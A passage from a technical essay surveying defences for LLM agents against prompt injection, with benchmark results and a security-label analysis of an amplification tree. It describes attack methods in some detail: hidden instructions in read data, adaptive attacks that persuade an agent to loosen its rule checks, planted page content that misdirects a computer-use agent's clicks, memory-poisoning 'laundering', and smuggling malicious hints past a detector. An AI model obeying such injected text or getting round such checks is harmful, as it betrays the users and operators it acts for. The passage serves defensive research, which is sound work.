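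The theorem holds even if an attacker fully controls the language model. But somebody must label the data sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. The calculus also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, but real ones lie outside it. To connect the theorem to the running software, Garby and colleagues assume that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities given the conversation so far.

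It is hard to ensure that every label is correct. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that designers usually treat the user's message as trusted, even though someone can trick a user into pasting in a stranger's text. They add that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

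Endorsement deliberately weakens the guarantee. Suppose an assistant sorts a stranger's email into one of eight categories and endorses the result. The sender can influence which category the assistant picks, which is at most three bits of influence, but cannot put other words into the trusted result. If a program endorses the entire email, the labels offer no protection against its contents. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data still cannot cause a leak of secrets.

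### Tasks completed and attacks blocked

Several developers have tested their designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated settings such as a bank account and a Slack workspace. Its 629 security cases hide malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded.

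FIDES stopped every injection in the benchmark when its policies were enforced. Without the policies, every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, allowed some practical attacks, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. Hiding text did make the policies less restrictive. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner using the same model when that model was GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when it was the reasoning model o1, though both models are now old.

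Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, which combines 16 tasks with nine attacks, and repeated each case three times. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 66.7 percent of the tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5 percent with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, turning the checks on lowered the completion rate from 70.8 to 37.5 percent. These drops are much larger than the one CaMeL's developers reported, but the rerun used different models and only one of the benchmark's settings.

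The checks made little difference to security in the same rerun. Across the two models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Most of the protection came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

Two of the five successful attacks show how a fixed plan can fail. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote its plan before seeing the file, but the plan was a program that could carry out whatever instruction the file contained.

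Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, tests its plan on an artificial copy of the environment until the plan works, and only then uses real data. Failed attempts therefore cannot carry untrusted text into later ones. With its labels enforced, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The comparison with CaMeL is somewhat biased in Randori's favor, because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse untrusted data in its plans. When the researchers forbade endorsement, Randori's completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75 to 62.5 percent. Because there were only 16 distinct tasks, all these completion rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points in either direction.

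In both attacks that beat Randori, the user told it to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels could have prevented this only by stopping the agent from using any untrusted file to make a payment, which would also have blocked the user's legitimate task. The CaMeL paper had already reported the same case and placed it outside its threat model. A system can ask the user to approve such payments, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading.

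A more flexible design can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let an agent look at data and then write more code, as long as each program passes an automatic check before it runs. For example, an agent that compiles a bibliography can write only entries that came from a trusted database, even if it has also read other material. An agent can also call other agents, which work under the same or stricter limits. Garby and colleagues report that enforcing such policies on AgentDojo's Slack tasks stopped all 105 attacks but cut completed tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

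### The right action in the wrong place

Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent can choose the right action and still perform it in the wrong place. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, give the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The review could contain an instruction to use the Title field. Even if the agent ignores that instruction, a misleading advertisement could make it click Title when it is looking for Description.

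Choudhary and colleagues carried out an attack of this second kind on CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use. CaMeL-CUA writes a program for the whole task in advance, but the program relies on a model that looks at the screen to locate each button. The task was to vote for a particular post on a forum. In 4 of 5 runs, content the researchers planted on the page made the model return the position of another post's downvote button, even though the program ran as written.

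Secure-CUA, an alternative to CaMeL-CUA, covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders. A model that sees only the covered screen writes a short program for the next action. The program specifies what to ask about the hidden parts, what type of answer to accept, and how to use it. An isolated model then answers the questions. A number or a yes-or-no answer can affect which action the program takes. The program handles free text only through a reference, and can only type it somewhere or include it in the final answer. Another model uses the covered screen to find where to click, and software inserts any free text last. The agent then writes a new program for the next screen, so it can respond to changes that CaMeL-CUA's single plan may not cover.

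Choudhary and colleagues tested whether these protections interfere with ordinary work. They ran Secure-CUA 6,000 times, using 400 tasks on four simulated websites, with five runs of each task on each of three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash). It completed 53.55 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 55.12 percent for an undefended agent and 13.17 percent for CaMeL-CUA. The gap between Secure-CUA and the undefended agent varied widely. With Gemini on one website, Secure-CUA scored 20.4 percentage points higher, while its worst result with Claude Opus 5 was 13.4 points lower. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the undefended agent. CaMeL-CUA's score may be low partly because it always used an older model, GPT-5, for planning.

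None of these runs included an attack. The case for Secure-CUA's security rests on a proof that assumes the software correctly identifies every part of the screen an attacker could control. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the rules for labelling those parts by hand for the four websites. The results therefore show that an agent can work well under these restrictions, but they do not measure how well the restrictions resist attacks.

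### Attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who studied a particular defence could devise better ones. Narisetty and colleagues argue that fixed tests have already misled the field once. Many developers of earlier defences, which tried to make models detect or refuse malicious instructions, reported attack success close to zero. Nasr and colleagues then attacked twelve of those defences using knowledge of how each worked, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Repeated attempts can also help an attacker. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, attack success rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63.0 percent with a hundred.

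A check in ordinary software may be harder to beat, because clever wording cannot change how it applies its rules. The attacker has to do damage through permitted actions or find a weakness in the rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested this idea on Progent, which compares each tool call with rules about permitted tools and arguments. Progent does not isolate the agent from untrusted text, so the agent may read the attacker's instructions and decide to follow them, but the rules limit what it can do next. A language model writes those rules and can loosen them during a task, so it is an obvious target.

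Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and that the rate stayed between roughly 0.5 and 4.2 percent under adaptive attacks they designed themselves. Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, repeated the test using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They paired eight tasks from each of three settings with every attack goal for that setting, and ran the whole experiment three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the model to loosen the rules.

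| Setting | Attack success with no defence | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, but the lower figure for the adaptive attack is weak evidence that it can stop a skilled attacker, because the milder wording may have made the agent less likely to follow the instruction in the first place. Narisetty and colleagues also did not try attacks optimised using the model's internal workings or attacks limited to permitted tools. The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the small model mostly ignored the hidden instructions there even without a defence. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent,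 and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The results are preliminary and have not passed peer review.

The downvote attack is more troubling, although it covers only one task. Choudhary and colleagues knew how CaMeL-CUA worked and targeted the component that its plan could not protect. CaMeL's developers had demonstrated two side channels in the original system. These attacks bypassed the controlled path, so a useful adaptive test has to cover the whole agent, including the parts that find buttons, handle errors and assign labels.

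### Telling the model to ask first

A simpler approach is to instruct the model to seek approval before it does anything dangerous. Jing (2026) tested this in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* with Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received the same instruction to require explicit approval for dangerous actions, then judged 150 cases five times. Some operations were harmless, some were openly dangerous, such as deleting protected files, and some were dangerous but disguised, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form. Jing reports that the models permitted 78.1 percent of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7 percent of the disguised ones.

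This count makes the instruction look worse than it was. Jing treated a request for approval as permission, assuming that the agent would approve its own request, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly and asked every time would have scored 100 percent. GPT-6 Astra did score 100 percent on the dangerous operations, but it asked for approval in 32.7 percent of all its calls. The 78.1 percent is therefore only an upper limit on how often the models would have gone ahead without asking.

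The experiment gives better evidence that the instruction is unreliable. Jing used the setting that should make a model's answers most repeatable, but five attempts at the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked for confirmation in 62.7 percent of its calls about harmless operations, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 28.0 percent. An instruction to ask for confirmation also achieves little if only the agent itself is available to answer.

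Jing's alternative enforces separation of duties in software. One component proposes an action, another applies fixed rules to it, a third carries out approved actions, and a fourth audits the records. With no controls, 98.3 percent of 117 disguised dangerous operations succeeded. The four-part design reduced this to 30.8 percent, and a sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, reduced it to 7.7 percent. These figures also count requests for approval as permission. The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox, though a test of the real sandbox on 66 operations gave 7.6 percent. The complete system refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks.

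In early versions of the design, the software checked a description of the action but not the file that would carry it out, so someone could replace the file after approval. In a test of seven such replacements, two deleted the file they targeted. Jing then tied each approval to the file's exact contents and made it valid only once. A reasoning tree could have the same flaw, since a later summary could change the meaning of an approved answer. If a step approves an answer, its approval should cover the exact text that passes upward.

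### Corrupted answers without forbidden actions

Many reasoning steps only give an answer. For example, the white text led the charity's root to recommend the bid, but it caused no payment, email or other tool call that a policy would block.

In the dual-LLM pattern, the privileged model could plan to recommend the bid if the quarantined model finds that the supplier meets the charity's requirements. The quarantined model reads the white text and reports that the supplier does. CaMeL could record that this finding came from the supplier's page, but a policy that protects payments and confidential files would not stop the agent from telling its user what it found. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is misleading text.

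Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Secure-CUA. Each program sets in advance how it will use an answer about untrusted content, but the answer may be wrong. If a program checks whether a page lists any safety complaints and receives a false "no", it takes the wrong branch even though it is running as designed.

Even very detailed checks on an agent's authority to act can miss errors in what it does. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, checks the authority behind each part of a proposed action separately. A coding agent may use an error log to identify which file failed, for instance, but not to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. In 400 test runs on code repositories, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorised action got through. Santos-Grueiro notes, however, that a diagnosis or a software patch can be wrong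 even when every part of the action had proper authority.

One of the two attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in its developers' tests produced only text. AgentDojo counted it as a success because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. The agent took no forbidden action, but if an attacker had written one of those reviews, a traveller who relied on the answer could still have booked the wrong hotel.

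A trust label can at least show the reader that an answer depends on untrusted text. Santos-Grueiro records this dependence when an agent copies untrusted text into a comment, and treats the comment as untrusted if another agent reads it later. In the charity's tree, the same rule would accurately mark the recommendation as untrusted, but the director still wouldn't know whether to follow it. Protecting the agent's judgment would require limits on how the supplier's page may affect the recommendation, even when the agent only answers.

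## Can a conclusion use untrusted evidence without being steered by it?

Noninterference would stop the supplier's web page from affecting the charity's recommendation at all, but the charity needs the supplier's price, and only the supplier can state it. Product reviews, witness statements and papers submitted to a journal raise the same difficulty. Their contents ought to affect the decision, even though their authors may want to mislead the reader.

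### Judgment integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, proposed a condition for such cases, which they call judgment integrity. Suppose an agent receives a question q and untrusted data d, and reaches a decision J(q, d), such as a review score or a choice between "accept" and "reject". An attacker then inserts some text δ (delta) into the data. The insertion is task-irrelevant if a correct reasoner would give the same answer with it as without it. Judgment integrity requires

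J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ,

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the insertion.

Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. An author adds a sentence claiming that leading experts widely regard the paper as the best work in its field. The sentence gives no instruction, and the agent takes no forbidden action after reading it. But the sentence adds nothing to the paper's technical contribution, so if it raises the review score, judgment integrity has failed. A new experiment could properly raise the score, but noninterference would forbid the agent to react to either addition.

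Judgment integrity then depends on what the correct reasoner is assumed to know. Suppose the supplier adds a false claim of twenty years' experience to its page. A reasoner who judges from the page alone might rightly change the answer, so the claim is relevant and is allowed to affect the agent's decision. In that case, judgment integrity offers no protection against ordinary deception. A reasoner who knows the facts would ignore the claim, so the agent must ignore it too, which means it must detect the lie. That standard comes close to requiring the agent to know the truth.

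Praise from experts is also sometimes relevant. A charity may sensibly give weight to a previous customer's reference, which differs from a boast on a web page mainly in who wrote it. The charity could list in advance what counts, such as price, insurance and financial health, and ignore everything else, but it would then miss anything important it had not thought to list. Letting the agent decide what is relevant as it reads avoids this problem, but the attacker's text can influence that decision too.

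The definition is still useful for testing, because an experimenter can choose insertions that are plainly irrelevant. If a reviewing agent accepts a paper in 40 percent of runs without the boast and 55 percent with it, the boast has raised the acceptance rate by 15 percentage points. As with Clark and Wilson's rule C5, passing such tests does not prove the property for every insertion. An agent that accepts every paper would also pass, so accuracy needs a separate test.

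Qu and colleagues compared their definition with eleven existing defences but made no measurements. None of the defences guarantees judgment integrity, though five have a mechanism that might help, such as a filter that removes injected instructions. Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that the property is too vague to be useful by arguing that naming it at least exposes a gap in current defences. That is fair, but designers still have no way to enforce the property. The remedies that researchers have measured each restrict some route by which untrusted text can influence a decision, without determining which influences are proper.

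### Limiting what the reader may pass on

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) introduced a system of the same name that divides the work between two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads untrusted text but cannot take any action that matters, while the Safe Agent can act but never sees the text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. Because the agents already share the trusted part of the context, the hint only has to supply what the Safe Agent is missing.

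The design assumes that only long injections work on strong models. A separate detector also blocks hints that look like attacks, and the Safe Agent's instructions are to treat hints as background information.

Hu and colleagues tested the design on 232 software bugs. They hid instructions in the bug reports telling the agent to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one. They also tested the design on two standard tool-use benchmarks.

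| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

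The row without hints shows how much a few words can help. An agent that knows nothing about a bug report fixes none of the bugs, while one that receives 100 characters at a time does as well as an agent that reads the whole report. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, completion fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent, but the AgentDojo average doesn't show this large loss because gains in the other settings offset it.

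Hu and colleagues also attacked their own design. They had one model repeatedly rewrite a malicious hint to persuade the Safe Agent, then planted text in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy the hint out. In a separate test, the Explore Agent obeyed every time. In the full system, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11, or 4.7 percent of all tasks. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded. They attribute the original successes to chance but still count them as security failures, and they claim no formal guarantee.

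They also varied the limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters. With longer hints, the Safe Agent completed more tasks and attackers succeeded more often, as the theory predicts, although the completion rates come from only 20 bugs. Even the 100-character limit is high for a low-bandwidth overseer. A hundred arbitrary lowercase letters can carry 470 bits, compared with 27 bits in Christiano's safer guess. The Explore Agent may also send a new hint at every step.

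All these tests count hijacked actions, not false conclusions. If the charity used Twin Agent, the Explore Agent could falsely report, "The supplier meets every requirement and has the lowest price." That takes 62 characters and gives no instruction, so an injection detector probably wouldn't block it. The limit on hint length leaves less room to argue for a strange action, but a false statement can be very short.

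### Showing items one at a time

Untrusted text can also influence a decision by changing how a model treats something else on the page. For example, a note beside two insurance quotes may contain an instruction for AI assistants to open the second instead of the first. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a system for web-browsing agents that prevents this by showing the model one page element at a time, such as a link, button or paragraph. For each element, the model receives the user's request, the element's own text and a list of the operations it has chosen so far, but not the text of earlier elements. It then decides whether to use that element. Ordinary software ties each decision to that element, so the note cannot cause a click on the second quote.

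The software also checks whether an element permits the proposed action, and it asks the user before acting on anything that a third party created or changed. To do this, it has to record who wrote each part of the page, because browsers do not. On 1,270 real pages, browsers attributed 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the site's owner.

Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and instructed the model to behave as if an attacker had already persuaded it. A planner that read the whole page followed the attack on 73.1 percent of them. With INTACT, 12.8 percent of the attacks produced a step in the plan, and each could at most lead to a request for the user's consent. Almost all of these attacks used the attacker's own elements as bait, often a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. Half of the attacks were designed to make the agent copy data from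 elsewhere on the page into a field the attacker controlled. INTACT never copied the data, because the model never saw the data and the field together.

INTACT's isolation has a gap because the model first reads larger pieces of the page and picks the one where it can best do the task, which avoids examining thousands of elements. An attacker can write a decoy that draws the model to the wrong piece. This may make the task fail, but the decoy cannot determine which action the model takes elsewhere.

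The same approach could help with some judgments. If the charity received five bids, it could have a separate call score each one against fixed criteria and let software rank the scores. Because each bid would be scored in isolation, a line in one bid calling the others fraudulent could not lower their scores, but it could still raise the score of the bid containing it, as the boast in the scientific paper might. Iqbal tested actions on web pages, so this extension to judgments is an inference.

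### Requiring independent agreement

A claim can also gain authority by passing through an agent's memory. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like something the agent worked out for itself, and the agent may send money to an account the stranger named. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering. An attacker can also launder a claim by getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or by planting it in several places so that it seems widely accepted.

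Louck's defence labels each item in memory with its origin when the agent stores it. Anything derived from untrusted text keeps the untrusted label, even if rewording makes it look trustworthy. An untrusted item may supply the recipient of a payment, or another security-relevant detail, only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. Louck cites Biba's model as a precursor of the labelling rule and Clark and Wilson's separation of duty as a precursor of the two-source rule.

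In tests on eight models, an undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 84 percent of direct attacks and 68 percent of laundering attacks. With the defence, it did so in none of the 192 trials of each kind. This is partly to be expected, because the rule forbids exactly the actions that the test counts as successes. The result also depends on correct labels and honest trusted sources. Louck also reproduced four of other researchers' published attacks. These succeeded in 38.2 percent of attempts against an undefended agent and never with the defence.

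Ignoring untrusted memories would make the defence easy to build but less useful. When Louck removed the option of confirmation by trusted sources, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96 to 77 percent.

Requiring several sources to confirm a claim works only if the sources are independent. Louck requires them to have separate identities and separate management, and to draw on no common source of data. In a test, two compromised sources that shared a data source got past a monitor that only counted confirmations, succeeding in 67 percent of attempts. They never got past a monitor that treated them as one source. Two compromised sources that didn't share a data source got past both monitors at the same 67 percent rate, until Louck raised the requirement to three sources.

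A small calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose the charity thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a supplier does bad work, and that a complaint is four times as likely if it does. One complaint raises the chance to about 31 percent. Three independent complaints multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the chance to about 88 percent. If a competitor wrote all three, they count as no more than one complaint, so the chance is 31 percent or less.

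Louck's rule is stricter than this arithmetic because it gives no weight to agreement among untrusted sources. An untrusted item can suggest a claim, but trusted sources must establish it. This suits payments, where a bank and a supplier register can often confirm an account number. But there may be no trusted source to confirm the charity's complaints, and discarding them would lose real evidence. The rule also covers only consequential actions, and Louck reports that bias in the agent's answers "remains high under all defenses", including this one.

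### Withholding context from a reasoning step

Twin Agent and INTACT protect actions. Two experiments from 2023 came closer to testing whether isolation protects a conclusion. They changed the information available to a language model while it answered questions.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways for a model to answer multiple-choice questions. They used 1,200 questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In factored decomposition, the model writes subquestions, answers each in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions, and then combines the answers. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed. The other two methods were an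 ordinary chain of thought and a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context.

In one test, the improper influence was a statement from the user that a particular wrong answer was probably correct. A separate test measured how often the final answer changed after a mistake was planted in the model's reasoning.

| Method | Normal accuracy | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | Answers changed by a planted mistake |
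|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after worked examples | 79.7% | 16.6 points | Not applicable |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

Splitting the question into subquestions protected the model only when it answered them in a context that left out the user's suggestion. Even then, some of the damage remained, probably because the suggestion was still present when the model wrote the subquestions and combined the answers. When all the subquestions were in one context with the suggestion, it did more damage than it did to an ordinary chain of thought.

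Separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points under normal conditions. Subtracting the losses in the table from normal accuracy suggests that they raised it when the user was misleading, to about 73 percent against 65 percent for chain of thought. This advantage did not extend to worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A", which changed accuracy by less than 3 points under each of the three reasoning methods.

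Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider it a good sign when planted mistakes change a model's answer, because this shows that the model relies on the reasoning it writes down. This reliance both helps and harms integrity, since a reader can more easily find out why the model reached its conclusion, but a false answer from one leaf is also more likely to change that conclusion.

Accuracy in the experiment may have dropped because the model sometimes generated subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. It might then repeat the same subquestion and fail again instead of rewording it.

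Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to a model's own mistakes. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers those questions and revises the draft. One draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When the model separately answered "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it said Chicago, and the revised list left her out. The researchers varied what the model could see while answering the checking questions. Their main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model.

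| What the checker sees | Correct entries in lists of people by birthplace | Correct entries in lists from Wikipedia categories | Accuracy score for biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| The draft and all the questions | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| All the questions, without the draft | 36% | 21% | Not tested |
| One question at a time, without the draft | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |

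A checker that saw the draft tended to repeat the draft's errors. Hiding the draft helped on both kinds of list, but separating the questions from one another made little further difference. The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the small differences may be noise.

A later step still has to see the draft to compare it with the checks. Adding a step that looked for inconsistencies between the two raised the biography score from 63.7 to 71.4, a larger gain than hiding the draft from the checker had brought. The best result came from using both methods together. Checking also removed correct answers. In the lists of people by birthplace, checking without the draft reduced wrong entries from an average of 2.95 to 0.68 per list, and correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38.

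Both experiments are old. Models that now reason at length before answering may respond differently to a misleading suggestion or a flawed draft, so the experiments' percentages may not apply to them. Some later work keeps the checking questions but answers them from a different source. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that drafts an answer from retrieved documents and then checks each claim against the same documents, fetching more only when its confidence is low. The check can catch a claim that the model invented, but it is much less likely to catch a false claim planted in a document, because the draft and the check both rely on that document.

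Tests of recent agents give newer measurements of how much losing context hurts performance, though in planning actions rather than answering questions. Iqbal had a model judge the plans for the 1,091 tasks when no attack was present. The model judged 10 percent of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9 percent for the planner that read the whole page. On 3.7 percent of tasks, it judged only the whole-page plan appropriate. These figures are uncertain, because the judge was the same model as the planner, could not decide about roughly a third of the plans, and never saw them carried out. INTACT also took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, against 2.5 seconds for the whole-page planner, and cost about twice as much.

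Some tasks suffer far more than average. INTACT's planner cannot compare values in different elements, so it cannot find the cheapest of five products by itself. This is suppression, the loss of information needed for a correct answer, and making each step more intelligent would not recover that information.

Part of the loss is avoidable when the aim is integrity. Radhakrishnan and colleagues withheld the whole original question from the subquestion steps, including harmless parts that might have made a subquestion clearer. Twin Agent withholds only the untrusted text and lets both agents see the trusted history, which is one reason such short hints can be enough. A designer who also needs to keep the question secret cannot do this.

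### A short answer can still be false

Suppose the charity asks a leaf whether the supplier has ever lost a contract because of poor work, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The supplier lost two such contracts last year, but it claims on its page that no customer has ever left. The leaf reads the page and answers "no". That answer cannot contain the white text, another supplier's name or a request for the audited accounts, but it is false, and the root may recommend the bid because of it.

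The one-bit limit means the supplier can obtain only conclusions that the root was already set up to reach, but one of those may be the mistake the supplier wants.

A one-word answer can be wrong even without an attacker. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed, in a few examples, that ChatGPT tended to agree with the statement in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong. In their Wikipedia test, yes-or-no questions produced lists in which 19 percent of entries were correct, compared with 22 percent for open questions, a small difference that fits the examples. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's error to the checker, which "Where was she born?" avoids. Making the reply shorter can therefore expose the checker to more unwanted influence from the question.

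The charity could catch the supplier's false "no" by finding the supplier's past customers in a public register of contracts and asking them, since the supplier does not write their replies.

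## Where do the boundaries go in an amplification tree?

Amplification, as proposed, has no secrecy or trust labels for its steps. But the rules of Bell–LaPadula and Biba apply to any two steps that exchange messages, so a designer can label the charity's tree and work out which messages to restrict for confidentiality and which for integrity. This mapping is inferred from the security models, and a tree with different labels needs boundaries in different places.

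### Labelling the charity's tree

The root knows the £50,000 limit and writes the recommendation, so it is secret and trusted. The audited accounts and the leaf that reads them are also secret and trusted. The supplier's web page is public and untrusted. The leaf that reads it is too, because it can be no more trusted than the text it reads and must hold no secrets that its searches could reveal. The private complaints and the leaf that reads them are secret and untrusted. The charity's director and the supplier are outside the tree but also receive messages. The director may see everything and counts as secret and trusted, while the supplier counts as public and untrusted.

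Restricting a message means blocking it or passing it through a check that someone approved beforehand. Each source has the same labels as the leaf that reads it, so neither aim restricts the reading, which leaves nine messages to consider.

| Message | From | To | Does confidentiality restrict it? | Does integrity restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root's question to the web leaf | Secret, trusted | Public, untrusted | Yes | No |
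| Web leaf's query to the supplier's site | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted | No | No |
| Web leaf's answer to the root | Public, untrusted | Secret, trusted | No | Yes |
| Root's question to the accounts leaf | Secret, trusted | Secret, trusted | No | No |
| Accounts leaf's answer to the root | Secret, trusted | Secret, trusted | No | No |
| Root's question to the complaints leaf | Secret, trusted | Secret, untrusted | No | No |
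| Complaints leaf's answer to the root | Secret, untrusted | Secret, trusted | No | Yes |
| Root's recommendation to the director | Secret, trusted | Secret, trusted | No | No |
| Charity's decision to the supplier | Secret, trusted | Public, untrusted | Yes | No |

The search query that revealed the limit in the charity's first mishap doesn't need its own check, as long as the web leaf never receives anything secret. The check should go one message earlier, on the root's question.

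With λ for secrecy and ω for trust, as before, the rule for a message from step i to step j is:

- Confidentiality restricts the message if λ(i) > λ(j), because the receiver has lower clearance than the sender.
- Integrity restricts the message if ω(i) < ω(j), because the receiver is more trusted than the sender.

The direction each condition restricts depends on the tree. In the charity's tree, a trusted root holds the secrets and the web leaf interacts with the outside world, so confidentiality restricts the question going down to that leaf and integrity restricts the answer coming up. The complaints leaf is cleared to see secrets, so only its answers need checking.

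No message in the table needs both checks. A message would need both if the charity published a list of approved suppliers and let the complaints leaf edit it. An anonymous accuser could then get a competitor removed from the list, and anyone who noticed the removal could guess that somebody had complained.

With only two levels of secrecy, the root is allowed to tell the complaints leaf the £50,000 limit, although that leaf has no use for it. The designer could add categories, as Lipner did, so that a step needs clearance for purchasing secrets as well as for secrets in general. The risk is modest while the leaf can write only to the root, but it would grow if someone gave the leaf a search tool. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) repeats Simon Willison's warning about the "lethal trifecta", an agent's combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send requests outside. The complaints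 leaf already has private data and untrusted content, so a search tool would give it all three. The web leaf has untrusted content and an outside connection, and it would have all three if the root carelessly included private data in a question.

### When the root answers the public

The two restrictions swap directions if the secrets are at the bottom of the tree and the outside world is at the top. Suppose the charity runs an assistant on its website, and a visitor asks how many people received debt advice last year. The root reads whatever visitors type, so it is public and untrusted. One leaf counts entries in the charity's case files and is secret and trusted. Confidentiality now restricts the answer the leaf sends up to the root, and integrity restricts the question the root sends down to the leaf.

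The answer needs a different check from the one that suited the web leaf, where the charity could require a number because a number cannot carry an instruction. Suppose the visitor asks how many people at 12 Mill Lane received debt advice. The answer "1" would pass that check but reveal something private about whoever lives there. The charity could refuse to give any count below ten, but a visitor could still ask for the total on Mill Lane and then for the total without number 12. If the answers are 132 and 131, the difference reveals the same information. A check for secrecy has to consider what an answer reveals when combined with earlier ones, which a restriction on format cannot do.

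On the way down the tree, the visitor's wording might lead the leaf to count people on the mailing list as clients, or to alter a record if it has permission. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for a similar case. A customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text to win a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words from the context before it writes a reply. The customer can still influence which cars the query finds, but the text about the discount is no longer in the context when the model states the price.

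Christiano's tree also needs integrity checks on the way down, which is why he limited subquestions as well as answers. In *Universality and security amplification*, the attack may already be in the group's original input, so every subquestion may carry some of the attacker's text to a worker who has not yet seen it. In the charity's tree, the director asks the original question and the hostile text enters only at the leaves. If the director pasted part of the supplier's email into the question, the root would be untrusted and Christiano's limit on subquestions would be useful there too.

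### Designs that meet only one aim

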